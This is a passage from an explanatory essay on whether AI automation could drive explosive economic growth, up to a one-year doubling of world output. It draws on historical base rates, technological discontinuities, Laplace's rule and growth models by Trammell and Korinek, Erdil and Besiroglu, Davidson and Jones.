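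Roodman's better argument is that steady growth needs an explanation too. In the standard model, growth settles at a constant rate because Robert Solow assumed that technology and labour grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. When Roodman assumes instead that output is reinvested in every input, including technology, constant growth almost never occurs. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it invests enough to double all four, the increase in the first three doubles output and the better technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy can then invest four times as much as before, which raises every input from two units to six and output to 36.

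The economist Charles Jones has suggested that steady population growth is the most plausible source of steady economic growth. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820 without slowing to match. Theory therefore can't guarantee that growth will stay at its present rate or predict when it might change. Technology drives the acceleration in Roodman's example, but the example also assumes that extra output produces extra labour, which is the part of the feedback loop that stopped working.

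### Whether AI could repair the loop

Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when families in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. World population kept accelerating until the 1960s because the change reached other countries later. He argues that once higher output no longer led to more people, capital and technology could not speed up growth on their own. Output per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate of near 2% a year since about 1900. The same theory explains both the long acceleration and the century of steady growth that followed, which the hyperbola alone cannot do.

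It also suggests how acceleration could return. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and other workers, extra output could buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output. Alexander makes the same point when he describes AI turning money into researchers. Yakovenko's limit would not apply either, because childhood and lifespan do not restrict how fast the number of computers can grow. The models in which AI replaces labour cover this possibility in detail.

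The past century gives some reason for doubt. A commenter on *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* objects that the population has roughly quadrupled since 1880 but the growth rate has not. Davidson reports that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about eighty years while growth in output per person has held steady. The usual explanation is that ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. AI researchers would face the same difficulty.

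In Roodman's example economy, output can still explode unless each doubling of technology cuts the advance that a given outlay buys by a factor of at least 512. His adaptation of American data for 1930–2015 gives a factor of only about eight. But the calculation assumes that extra output produces more labour and more of every other input except natural resources, and this has not been true of human labour for over a century. Whether AI could make it true again depends on how much of the work AI systems can do, and curves fitted to past population or output don't contain that information.

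## How often so much has changed so quickly

Forecasters can also use a *base rate* instead of the curves. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and it gives a starting probability before anyone considers what is special about AI. World output has never doubled within a year, so the count has to include the closest cases: the years when world output grew fastest, national economies that surged, and single technologies or institutions that changed abruptly. Some of these surges barely changed how people lived, and in several of them political decisions mattered more than inventions.

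### The fastest years for the world

World output grew fastest in 1964, by 6.6%, and fell furthest in 2020, by 2.8%, according to Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth*, an annual series since 1961. The growth in 1964 was equal to about 2.2 ordinary years of growth. Part of it came from population growth, which FRED's *Population Growth for World* puts at 2.1% that year. Output per person rose by 4.4%, calculated from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*. Growth was also strong in the years on either side, but Worldometer's *Global Real GDP* shows output rising by only about 25% between 1962 and 1966, while even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would require it to double in four years.

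The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014) attributes the growth of those years to postwar reconstruction in Europe and Asia and to what was then the longest American economic expansion on record. *The Golden Age of Global Economic Growth 1950–1970* (2025) adds American aid to Europe, full-employment policies and technological advances that raised productivity and trade. Technology therefore contributed, but much of the speed came from rebuilding and from countries adopting methods already common in the United States. Daily life changed a great deal as millions of households acquired their first car, refrigerator and television, but this took decades. According to the OECD's *The World Economy*, world output grew sixfold between 1950 and 1998, an average of 3.9% a year.

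The fastest growth since then, 5.7% in 2021, was a rebound from a 3.4% fall the year before, according to figures from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD reported in Alchempro's *World real GDP expands 5.7% in 2021, fastest growth since 1973* (2022). Over the two years, output grew by about 2% in total, less than in one ordinary year.

Researchers at AI Impacts went much further back, looking for accelerations more abrupt than Christiano's slow takeoff. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) counts a doubling of output in *n* years as abrupt if output had never before doubled in 4*n* years or less. The researchers applied this test at each date in Wikipedia's estimates of world output, most of which come from De Long.

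They found two cases in which output doubled within a period after never having doubled in one four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, and probably had not doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. Records for that time are sparse, but at the pace just before 10,000 BC a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The three centuries after 1300 are nearly a third case. Output doubled then and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years before 1200. Part of the rise after 1300 was also recovery, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

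The industrial revolution is not on the list because growth sped up gradually enough that each doubling came after one that had taken at most four times as long. The only precedents for an abrupt takeoff of the world economy are therefore from early farming, where the faster of the two doublings took a thousand years and the figures are least reliable.

### National booms and rebounds

Single countries have grown much faster than the world, and one may have more than doubled its output in a year.

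| Economy | Year | Growth in output | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | 1997 | 71% or 150% | New oil fields |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1996 | 89% | Recovery from war |
| Macau | 2023 | 81% | Recovery from the pandemic |
| Guyana | 2022 | 62% | New oil fields |
| Ireland | 2015 | About 26% | Companies moving assets on paper |

Equatorial Guinea pumped 17,000 barrels of oil a day at the end of 1996 and 83,000 two years later. In 1999 the IMF put growth in 1997 at 71%, but Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* gives 150%, so whether this small country's output doubled in one year depends on the estimate. The economy outside the oil fields changed far less. Between 2000 and 2002, according to the IMF, total output grew by an average of 24% a year and non-oil output by about 5%. Total output has shrunk in most years since 2013, and the World Bank's *Equatorial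 Guinea Economic Update 2025* reports that more than half the population still lives in poverty.

Guyana's boom has lasted longer. Its first oil flowed in December 2019, and Our World in Data's *Guyana’s oil-driven economy has seen the world’s fastest growth in GDP* ranks its growth per person over the past decade above every other country's. The annual rates that Global Finance lists for 2020 to 2024 compound to a fivefold increase, an average of about 38% a year, which is above the 30% threshold for explosive growth. But oil and the services around it grew from 0.2% of the economy in 2015 to 57.3% in 2022, as S&P Global's *The world’s fastest growing economy* (2023) reports. Foreign companies brought drilling methods that already existed, and customers abroad bought the oil. The world as a whole has no outside suppliers or customers, so a small country's oil boom is weak evidence of how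 fast world output can grow.

The recoveries are even less relevant. Macau's 81% growth was the highest in the world in the CIA's *Country Comparisons*. But its output had fallen by 54% in 2020 and another 21% in 2022, on Global Finance's figures, so even after its record year it was still about a fifth poorer than in 2019. Bosnia's figure comes from a table of World Bank data posted online by the user bumbeishvili. Output there roughly tripled between 1994 and 1997, while a peace agreement ended the war. People's lives certainly changed, but the cause was political, and much of the growth restored what the war had destroyed. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude such growth by comparing output with its earlier peak.

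Ireland's jump was mostly an effect of accounting. Multinational companies moved intellectual property and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries, so the earnings from those assets began to count as Irish output. Irish residents did not become a quarter richer, and Ireland's statistics office later introduced a separate measure that leaves out much of this activity.

East Asia's booms are the best national evidence of rapid change, because they transformed ordinary lives and lasted for decades. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and, mainly after its 1978 reforms, China all had years of double-digit growth. At 10% a year, output grows almost sevenfold in twenty years. Many people born in farming villages without electricity grew old in cities of high-rise flats. Their world did become unrecognisable, but it took a generation rather than a year. Even in East Asia, double-digit growth was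 exceptional. *Here's how global GDP has changed over the past 40 years* (World Economic Forum, 2022) gives average growth of 4.9% for East Asia and the Pacific over four decades.

These booms are weak evidence about growth at the technological frontier. A poorer country can buy machines that took other people decades to invent, send its students abroad and sell to customers far richer than its own. As it closes the gap, less remains to copy and growth slows, as it did in Japan and then in South Korea. The leading economies have to invent what they adopt next. Governments also did a lot to cause the booms, through land reform, schooling and export promotion, and many countries with access to similar technology never boomed.

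The East Asian booms are better evidence of how fast a society can absorb existing technology. If AI systems produced usable designs faster than people could put them to work, the richest countries would be in much the same position as South Korea in the 1960s, with many methods available but too few factories and trained staff to use them. The East Asian record would then suggest growth of around 10% a year, or about three years of ordinary growth in one, unless machines also did the building and the learning.

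### Jumps in single technologies

Technologies have jumped much further ahead of their past trends than economies have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived compared with the previous trend. For example, suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, made in five years, so it arrived 95 years early.

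The researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. In 20 of them, they found at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and in 15, at least one equal to more than a hundred years. Many of the trends were too short or noisy to extrapolate with confidence, so the researchers also judged which jumps were clear breaks with the past. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century, affecting 12 of the trends. These jumps averaged about one per trend every thousand years. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to jump, so 12 in 38 is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

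*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin. Some of these jumps came from steady progress. Aircraft had been improving for sixteen years before 1919, but they could not count towards the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Other jumps happened because somebody chose to fund an unusual project. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous known record was about one mile, apparently because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and would accept poor accuracy and a small shell.

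The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a steady trend. But the size of British warships had been rising roughly along a hyperbola, like the curves in the previous section. That hyperbola would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it. Ships did not keep growing along this curve. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

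Most of the jumps affected a single feature of a product, such as its size or speed, rather than its overall benefit to users. Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, and the other trends averaged 0.7. The first Atlantic cable beat ships by days for a short message, but anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. Penicillin produced no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Grace noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, a jump accompanied the change. If that holds up, a jump is a warning that faster progress may follow, but she calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

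Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. Explosive power per dollar may not have improved. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including a share of development costs, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400.

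A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that researchers can make any jump disappear by picking a suitable measure, and that what mattered about the nuclear bomb was that physics allowed it at all. The second point seems right for a war, but cost matters more in an economy, because people replace an old method when the new one is cheaper. This is one way a capability can jump while output and daily life change little.

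The bomb is also relevant to Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear pile that suddenly runs out of control. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* argues that the chain reaction explains only a tiny part of the jump in explosive power. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over that time, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate each year. The jump was so large mainly because atomic nuclei hold vastly more energy than chemical bonds. Its speed depended on a government at war, which spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, about 90% of it on factories and producing the fissile material.

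### When governments set the pace

The rest of the American war economy depended much less on new science. In February 1942, car makers stopped building cars for civilians and switched their plants to making tanks, engines and aircraft. American factories produced about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, while military spending rose from around 2% of national output to nearly 40%. Total output grew by almost 19% in 1942, the fastest annual growth in the official American series, which starts in 1929.

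The American mobilisation for the Second World War is the best example of very fast growth in a country that already had the most advanced technology. It shows that a rich economy can reorganise its industry within a year or two once the government is the main customer and can order private firms to stop making other things. But the United States could draw on millions of unemployed people and idle factories in 1940, which it could only do once. Most of the extra output went to the war and not to households, which faced rationing, and output fell sharply when the war ended. Even with all these advantages, the economy grew in its best year by about as much as it would in six ordinary years.

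The spring of 2020 came closer to making daily life unrecognisable. Within a few weeks, governments closed schools to most of the world's pupils and told billions of people to stay at home. Millions began to work, study and see their doctors by video. World output fell that year, so the most abrupt change in daily life that many people can remember appears in the growth figures as a recession.

A virus caused the emergency and governments decided on the response. Video calls and cheap laptops, already years old, made it easier for office workers to stay at home, but had not emptied offices on their own. The episode is good evidence that institutions can act within weeks when leaders agree that they must. However, they mostly used this speed to stop things, such as by closing schools, which is easier than designing better ones. Much of daily life later returned to its earlier pattern, though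 working from home remained far more common than before.

### Turning the record into a probability

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate the chance of an event that has seldom or never happened. He assumed that, before any evidence, every possible value of the chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the event then happens *s* times in *n* trials, the best estimate of its chance in the next trial is

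(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no one-year doubling of world output in 200 years, the estimate is 1/202, or about 0.5% a year. Under the same assumptions, after *n* years without a doubling, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). For the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, that gives 27%.

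These numbers are softer than they look. The record contains no real success, so the whole of the 0.5% comes from the imaginary one. Some statisticians would add only half a success and half a failure, which cuts the result to 0.25%. The choice of starting date matters even more:

| Years without a one-year doubling | Chance in the next year | Chance between 2027 and 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (the annual series, 1961–2024) | 1.5% | 53% |
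| 200 (roughly the industrial era) | 0.5% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 3.6% |
| 12,000 (roughly since farming began) | 0.008% | 0.6% |

The long record contains more evidence, but most of it concerns farmers and hunters who could not have doubled world output in a year. The short record covers only economies like today's, but it makes the estimate depend more on the imaginary success. Using 200 years is a compromise with no mathematical justification.

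Another approach is to count changes of growth regime per doubling of output instead of per year. Hanson's three growth modes, including the present one, have each lasted about eight doublings, which gives two changes in some 24 doublings. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of a new regime at 3/26, or about 12%, per doubling. At 3% annual growth, output would double three more times by 2100, giving a 30% chance of at least one new regime.

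That happens to be close to the 27% above, but the two methods respond differently to events. If growth rose to 10% for ordinary reasons, the economy would double ten times before 2100, and the chance of a new regime would rise to about 65% when counting by doublings. The estimate based on calendar years would not change. Estimating a yearly rate from Hanson's two changes since farming began would give only about 2% by 2100. Counting by doublings makes sense if growth itself brings about the next regime, for example by funding more research. If the cause has nothing to do with growth, it makes sense to count calendar years instead. Even a new regime might not double the economy within a year, since a tenfold rise in the growth rate would still leave a doubling time of more than two years.

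Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the two researchers whose definition of explosive growth appeared earlier, disagreed about which history to count. In *The Great Inflection*, their debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, they define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Assuming AI that can do most or all of the work people do, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20%.

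Besiroglu thinks history rules out a very low starting probability of another acceleration, because growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and East Asia has had double-digit growth. Clancy looked instead at transformative technologies such as electricity, modern chemistry and computers, which remade the material world while American growth per person stayed near 2% a year for over a century. He accepted that the past accelerations leave some chance of another, but pointed out that economists don't usually attribute any of them, or the Asian booms, to a sudden influx of intelligence.

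Under Laplace's rule, the estimate depends heavily on this choice. If the relevant cases are farming and industry, growth exploded in both, and the rule gives a 75% chance that it will explode next time. If they are electricity, chemistry and computers, growth exploded in none of the three, and the rule gives 20%. All five together give 43%. Neither man did this calculation, but the first two results are fairly close to their own estimates. Both lists are also somewhat biased. People remember the farming and industrial revolutions as turning points because growth sped up, so a list of accelerations can hardly include a failure. Clancy's list starts after the industrial revolution, so it leaves out the clearest success.

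Besiroglu answered Clancy that electricity and computers never fully replaced human labour. AI could do so and restart the feedback loop between output and ideas, which would put it in the same class as farming and industry. Clancy replied that technology has been taking over human work all along, including mental work. Books replaced some teaching in person, and electronic computers replaced people who did calculations by hand. He added that a 100-million-fold increase in the computing power used to train AI over the previous decade had not raised growth. Besiroglu thought past automation differed because it came in small pieces, each requiring costly changes elsewhere, while AI that can do everything a person can might take over many tasks at once.

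By the end, Besiroglu considered anything between 25% and 75% reasonable. Clancy suggested they meet again once output per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

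## Whether full automation could double world output in a year

No economy has ever had machines that could do everything people do, so Besiroglu and Clancy could not settle their disagreement by looking at past cases. Economists have instead adapted existing growth models, most of which predict much faster growth once machines replace workers. In some of these models growth settles at a higher constant rate, and in others it keeps rising. The difference matters because growth that settled at 30% a year would count as explosive but would never double output within a year.

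### Growth while people do the work

The usual model writes output as

*Y* = *A* *K*^*α* *L*^(1−*α*),

where *K* is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *α* is about a third, which is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The exponents on capital and labour add up to one, so the two together have *constant returns*: a second identical factory with a second identical workforce doubles output. Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the extra machines have to share the same workers.

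For this reason, saving alone can't produce lasting growth. Each round of investment adds less output than the one before, while a larger stock of machines costs more to maintain. Output per person keeps growing only if technology improves. Suppose *A* rises by 1.33% a year. Some of the extra output goes into new capital, which raises output again, and growth in output per person settles at 2% a year, the usual pace of the leading economies. With population growth of 1%, total output would grow by about 3% a year.

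Because any number of factories can use the same idea, an economy that doubled its capital, labour and technology would more than double its output. Economists call this *increasing returns*. At present these returns don't speed up growth, because extra output no longer leads to more people.

The tendency of ideas to get harder to find also works against acceleration. A common way to write it is

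growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^*λ* / *A*^*φ*,

where *R* is research effort. A positive *φ* means that each percentage gain takes more research as technology advances, and a *λ* below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*φ* measures the *returns to research effort*. If research effort grows by 1% a year for a long time, technology grows by *r*%. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated this ratio in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their figure for the economy as a whole is about one third, according to Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models that they revised in September 2025. At that value, research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 1.33%. Human researchers can't multiply at that pace for ever if the population stops growing.

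### Machines that do all the work

The simplest model of full automation removes the need for workers and leaves research unchanged. Output becomes *mK* + *BL*, where *m* is the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines and *B* is the yearly output of a person. Machines can now make more machines without people to run them. If people invest a fraction *s* of output, and new machines start producing the year after they are built, the machine economy grows at a rate of *s* × *m* a year, ignoring wear.

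Whether that is fast depends on *m*. American capital, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at $70 trillion, helps to produce about $29 trillion of output a year, or some 40 cents per dollar of capital. If machines alone produced 40 cents a year per dollar of their cost, and people invested a quarter of output, growth would be 10%. At the same rate of investment, growth of 30% would require $1.20 per dollar, and doubling output in a year would require $4. The machines would therefore have to be cheap, as well as able to do every job, for output to double in a year.

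In the second of their three arguments for explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be to produce it. They keep technology fixed and let people invest in both ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output saved. They put the actual cost at about $15,000, based on the price of machine-learning hardware and a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that price, an economy that saves 20% of its output would just reach 30% growth. Many Western countries have saved that much, and several in East Asia have saved considerably more.

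In the same model, growth rises with the saving rate and varies with the cost of an AI worker to the power −0.7. Cutting this cost by three-quarters, to a little under $4,000, would be enough to turn 30% growth into a one-year doubling, as would saving about half of output. The calculation assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and nobody knows how realistic that is. It also holds hardware prices constant, which is pessimistic given how they have fallen. If AI workers become available a few years after they are paid for, the predicted growth is only slightly lower.

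In a 2001 model by Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu also describe, annual growth rises from 4.3% before machine intelligence to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he put at 40%. Output would then double in about two years.

Natural resources are the obvious limit, since machines cannot build more land. Trammell and Korinek note that resources receive less than 5% of income and that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. They then assume that machines do all production and resources keep a 5% share of income. In the present economy, where capital's share is a third, output per person grows 1.5 times as fast as technology. Under full automation, the multiplier becomes 1/0.05, or 20, so technology that improves by 1.33% a year would produce growth of about 30%.

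This is the clearest case of a model in which growth levels off near 30%, but that figure depends heavily on the resource share. A share of 10% would give 14% growth, and a share of 2% would give 94%. With a 5% share, technology would have to improve by 3.5% a year for output to double annually. Growth would also approach its final rate slowly. If machines began by producing 40 cents of output per dollar, growth would start near 10% and take about a century to reach 20%.

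Without a resource limit, the machine economy's growth rate rises for as long as *m* does. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. But if *m* improves at technology's present pace, annual growth takes more than seventy years to rise from 30% to 100%. Full automation would therefore make output double in a year soon only if technology also began to improve faster, or if machines were very cheap to begin with.

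People's incomes need not double along with output. In nearly all of these models, the share of income that goes to wages falls towards zero as machines multiply. Wages may still rise if people and machines remain even slightly complementary, but in the model with limited resources they can stagnate or fall. The incomes of people who own machines would rise sharply. Wage earners' daily lives would depend on taxes, transfers and prices.

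### Machines that also produce ideas

Machines could also take over research while people continue to do everything else. The supply of artificial researchers would then grow in line with output, and output in line with technology. Substituting *A* for *R* in the research equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*φ*). Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

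At the estimated value of one third, automated research alone does not cause an explosion. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it. There could still be a burst of progress before growth settled at that rate. They write that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years.

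The value of *r* might also be higher for machines. As more people have gone into research, the average ability of researchers has probably declined, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best AI system. Correcting for this decline raises the estimate to three fifths, according to work by Ekerdt and Wu that Trammell and Korinek cite. The value also varies widely between fields. The workforce in semiconductor research has grown only a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips, which suggests an *r* of about 5 if chips owe nothing to progress elsewhere. Estimates for AI software are above 1, which raises the possibility that software could explode on its own, but most of the economy lies outside chips and software.

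If machines do both the research and the production, the condition becomes far easier to meet. Better technology raises output, and the extra output buys more machines, which raise output again and also do more research. Growth accelerates whenever

*r* + *α* > 1,

where *α* is now the exponent on everything that output can buy. With today's *α* of a third, *r* would have to exceed two thirds, so even the corrected estimate falls short. With full automation and a 5% resource share, *α* is 0.95 and *r* has to exceed only 0.05.

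Erdil and Besiroglu use the same condition in their first argument for explosive growth. They take *r* to be 0.32, so growth in their model accelerates if *α* is above 0.68. They consider the argument moderately strong, because this kind of model also accounts for the acceleration before 1900 and the steadier growth since. They also give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more than the number of researchers.

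The acceleration could be gradual. If *r* is 0.32, *α* is 1 and researchers don't duplicate one another's work, this model's smooth path takes almost ten years to go from 30% annual growth to a year in which output doubles. Output rises more than fortyfold in that time, and the formula gives infinite output about six years after the one-year doubling begins. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, because the economy would complete a four-year doubling long before a one-year doubling.

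Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy makes a similar argument. If capital could replace workers effectively, more output would again produce more ideas, which would in turn raise output. Davidson chose 30% annual growth as the threshold to examine, but nothing in his argument would hold growth at that rate. In a model where capital can replace workers effectively, growth therefore passes 30% and reaches a one-year doubling unless something outside the equations prevents it.

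Explosive growth requires much less automation in a more recent paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its model, progress in one field of research supplies better tools to others, and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast episode about the work, lists the loops as software quality, hardware quality and general technological progress.

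An invented example shows why the loops add up. Suppose that each time total past research effort doubles, software quality doubles 0.7 times and chip quality doubles 0.5 times. Neither is enough by itself. But the number of artificial researchers depends on software quality multiplied by chip quality, so it doubles 1.2 times each time past effort doubles, and research speeds up.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Growth passes through every higher finite rate before it becomes infinite, so this model does reach a one-year doubling. It is the least tested of the results here. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as simple and calibrate it to recent trends in AI progress, which might not continue for six years under such different conditions.

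| Machines do | Condition | Growth that follows | One-year doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production, with a resource limit (Trammell and Korinek) | Resources keep 5% of income; technology improves at its present pace | Settles near 30% | No |
| All production, with savings buying AI workers (Erdil and Besiroglu) | An AI worker costs $15,000; people save a fifth of output | Settles near 30% | Only if AI workers become about four times cheaper or saving rises to about half |
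| Research only (Trammell and Korinek) | *r* is one third | A temporary burst, then slow growth | Not in the long run |
| Production and research (Erdil and Besiroglu; Davidson's 2021 report) | *r* + *α* is above 1 | Keeps rising | Yes |
| Software research and 5% of other work (Davidson and colleagues) | Feedback loops outweigh diminishing returns | Infinite within six years | Yes |

All the models in which growth keeps rising assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a million of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption implausible, although its author still thinks automated research will probably cause an explosion. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, for example, a laboratory can complete only twelve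 a year, however many researchers it has. Trammell and Korinek show that under a fixed limit of this kind, automated research can only raise growth towards a ceiling. Better technology could raise the ceiling by shortening experiments, but they say that one can only speculate about how much.

They add that research may require information that comes from making and using things, in which case even a huge number of brilliant virtual researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy. Companies might also stop paying for research if each invention became obsolete before it earned back its cost. Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument avoids both problems because it assumes no technological progress, but at the prices they use it reaches at most 30%.

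### What happens when some tasks stay slow

The most important objection is that automation might not be full, because machines might become superb at most tasks but remain poor at a few that everything else depends on. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which such tasks can limit growth even when automation is nearly complete. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that live entertainment and similar work take a growing share of spending because their productivity hardly rises.

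How strong the effect is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a number that measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Above one, people can largely do without whatever is scarce. Below one, scarce tasks hold back the whole. Suppose that the economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks with an elasticity of 0.5. If the quantities of work done in the two groups are *X* and *Z*, output is

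*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*X* + 0.5/*Z*).

Both quantities start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes the first group ten times as productive, *X* becomes 10 and output becomes 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82, a rise of 82%. Even if *X* becomes infinite, output only doubles. With an elasticity of exactly one, a tenfold gain in half the tasks would multiply output by 3.16, and larger gains would raise it without limit.

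With an elasticity of 0.5, the gains run out because the improved tasks become so cheap that their share of all spending falls from half to 9% after the tenfold gain. Software is about 2% of American output, so on the same assumptions an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

The example is a little too pessimistic, because it keeps everybody in the same job. If people did both groups of tasks before and machines then take over the first, the workers can move to the second and double the amount done there. Output can then reach 4. The general formula in Trammell and Korinek gives these ceilings when machines are unlimited, the elasticity is 0.5 and people originally did everything:

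| Share of tasks that machines can do | Ceiling if workers stay in their tasks | Ceiling if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the original output | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These ceilings limit how large output can get, but they put little limit on how fast it gets there. In an economy where people still do a tenth of the work at their present productivity and nobody changes jobs, the other nine tenths must become 2.25 times as productive for output to double. A second doubling requires a further 2.7-fold gain, and a third requires a further sixfold gain. A fourth is impossible, since output can't exceed ten times its original level. If technology improved fast enough, output could therefore double in each of three consecutive years before the remaining human tasks prevented another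 doubling.

Growth can also last if the set of human tasks keeps shrinking. In the model where workers move and capital grows as fast as output, the economy grows at a constant rate if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.5, 3% growth requires automating 1.5% of the remaining tasks each year, 30% growth requires 12%, and doubling output every year requires 29%. The share automated each year would therefore have to be about twenty times as high for output to double annually as for automation alone to produce 3% growth.

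In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to estimate such quantities from American data. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Around half of past growth came from automation, according to a summary of a talk on the paper (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

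In simulations of the future, the tasks that improve slowly, called weak links, hold growth back for a long time. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites two results from the early March version of the simulation paper. Output is 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, where everything improves as fast as computer chips, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040, or about four ordinary years of growth in one, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains.

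Bayesian Investor accepts much of this approach but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation may come earlier than the paper allows. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if enough tasks are automated quickly enough. The two sides share most of the theory and differ mainly on how quickly the last tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti have the advantage of decades of data on the American economy, but those data come from machines that each did a narrow range of work. If AI systems can learn new tasks as readily as people do, the past pace of automation may be a poor guide to the future.

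New kinds of work might keep appearing, as they have in the past, but Trammell and Korinek answer that human abilities are finite, so machines that matched all of them could also do any newly invented job. A stronger objection is that people may prefer a human nurse, priest or musician, however good the machine is, and might spend more on those services as they get richer. But average world income is around a sixth of the American level, so output could grow about sixfold before the average person caught up with the average American, let alone ran out of things to buy.

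Erdil and Besiroglu include this preference for human work among nine counterarguments. Others include regulation, inputs such as land and energy that are hard to expand quickly, slow automation, and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. They think many of the objections are weak because nobody has worked out how much growth each would still allow. A physical limit, for instance, may be so far above present output that output could double many times before reaching it. They take regulation more seriously, though they argue that it would have to be lasting and worldwide. None of the nine seems decisive to them, but given all nine together, they are not confident that explosive growth would follow.

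### One doubling or many

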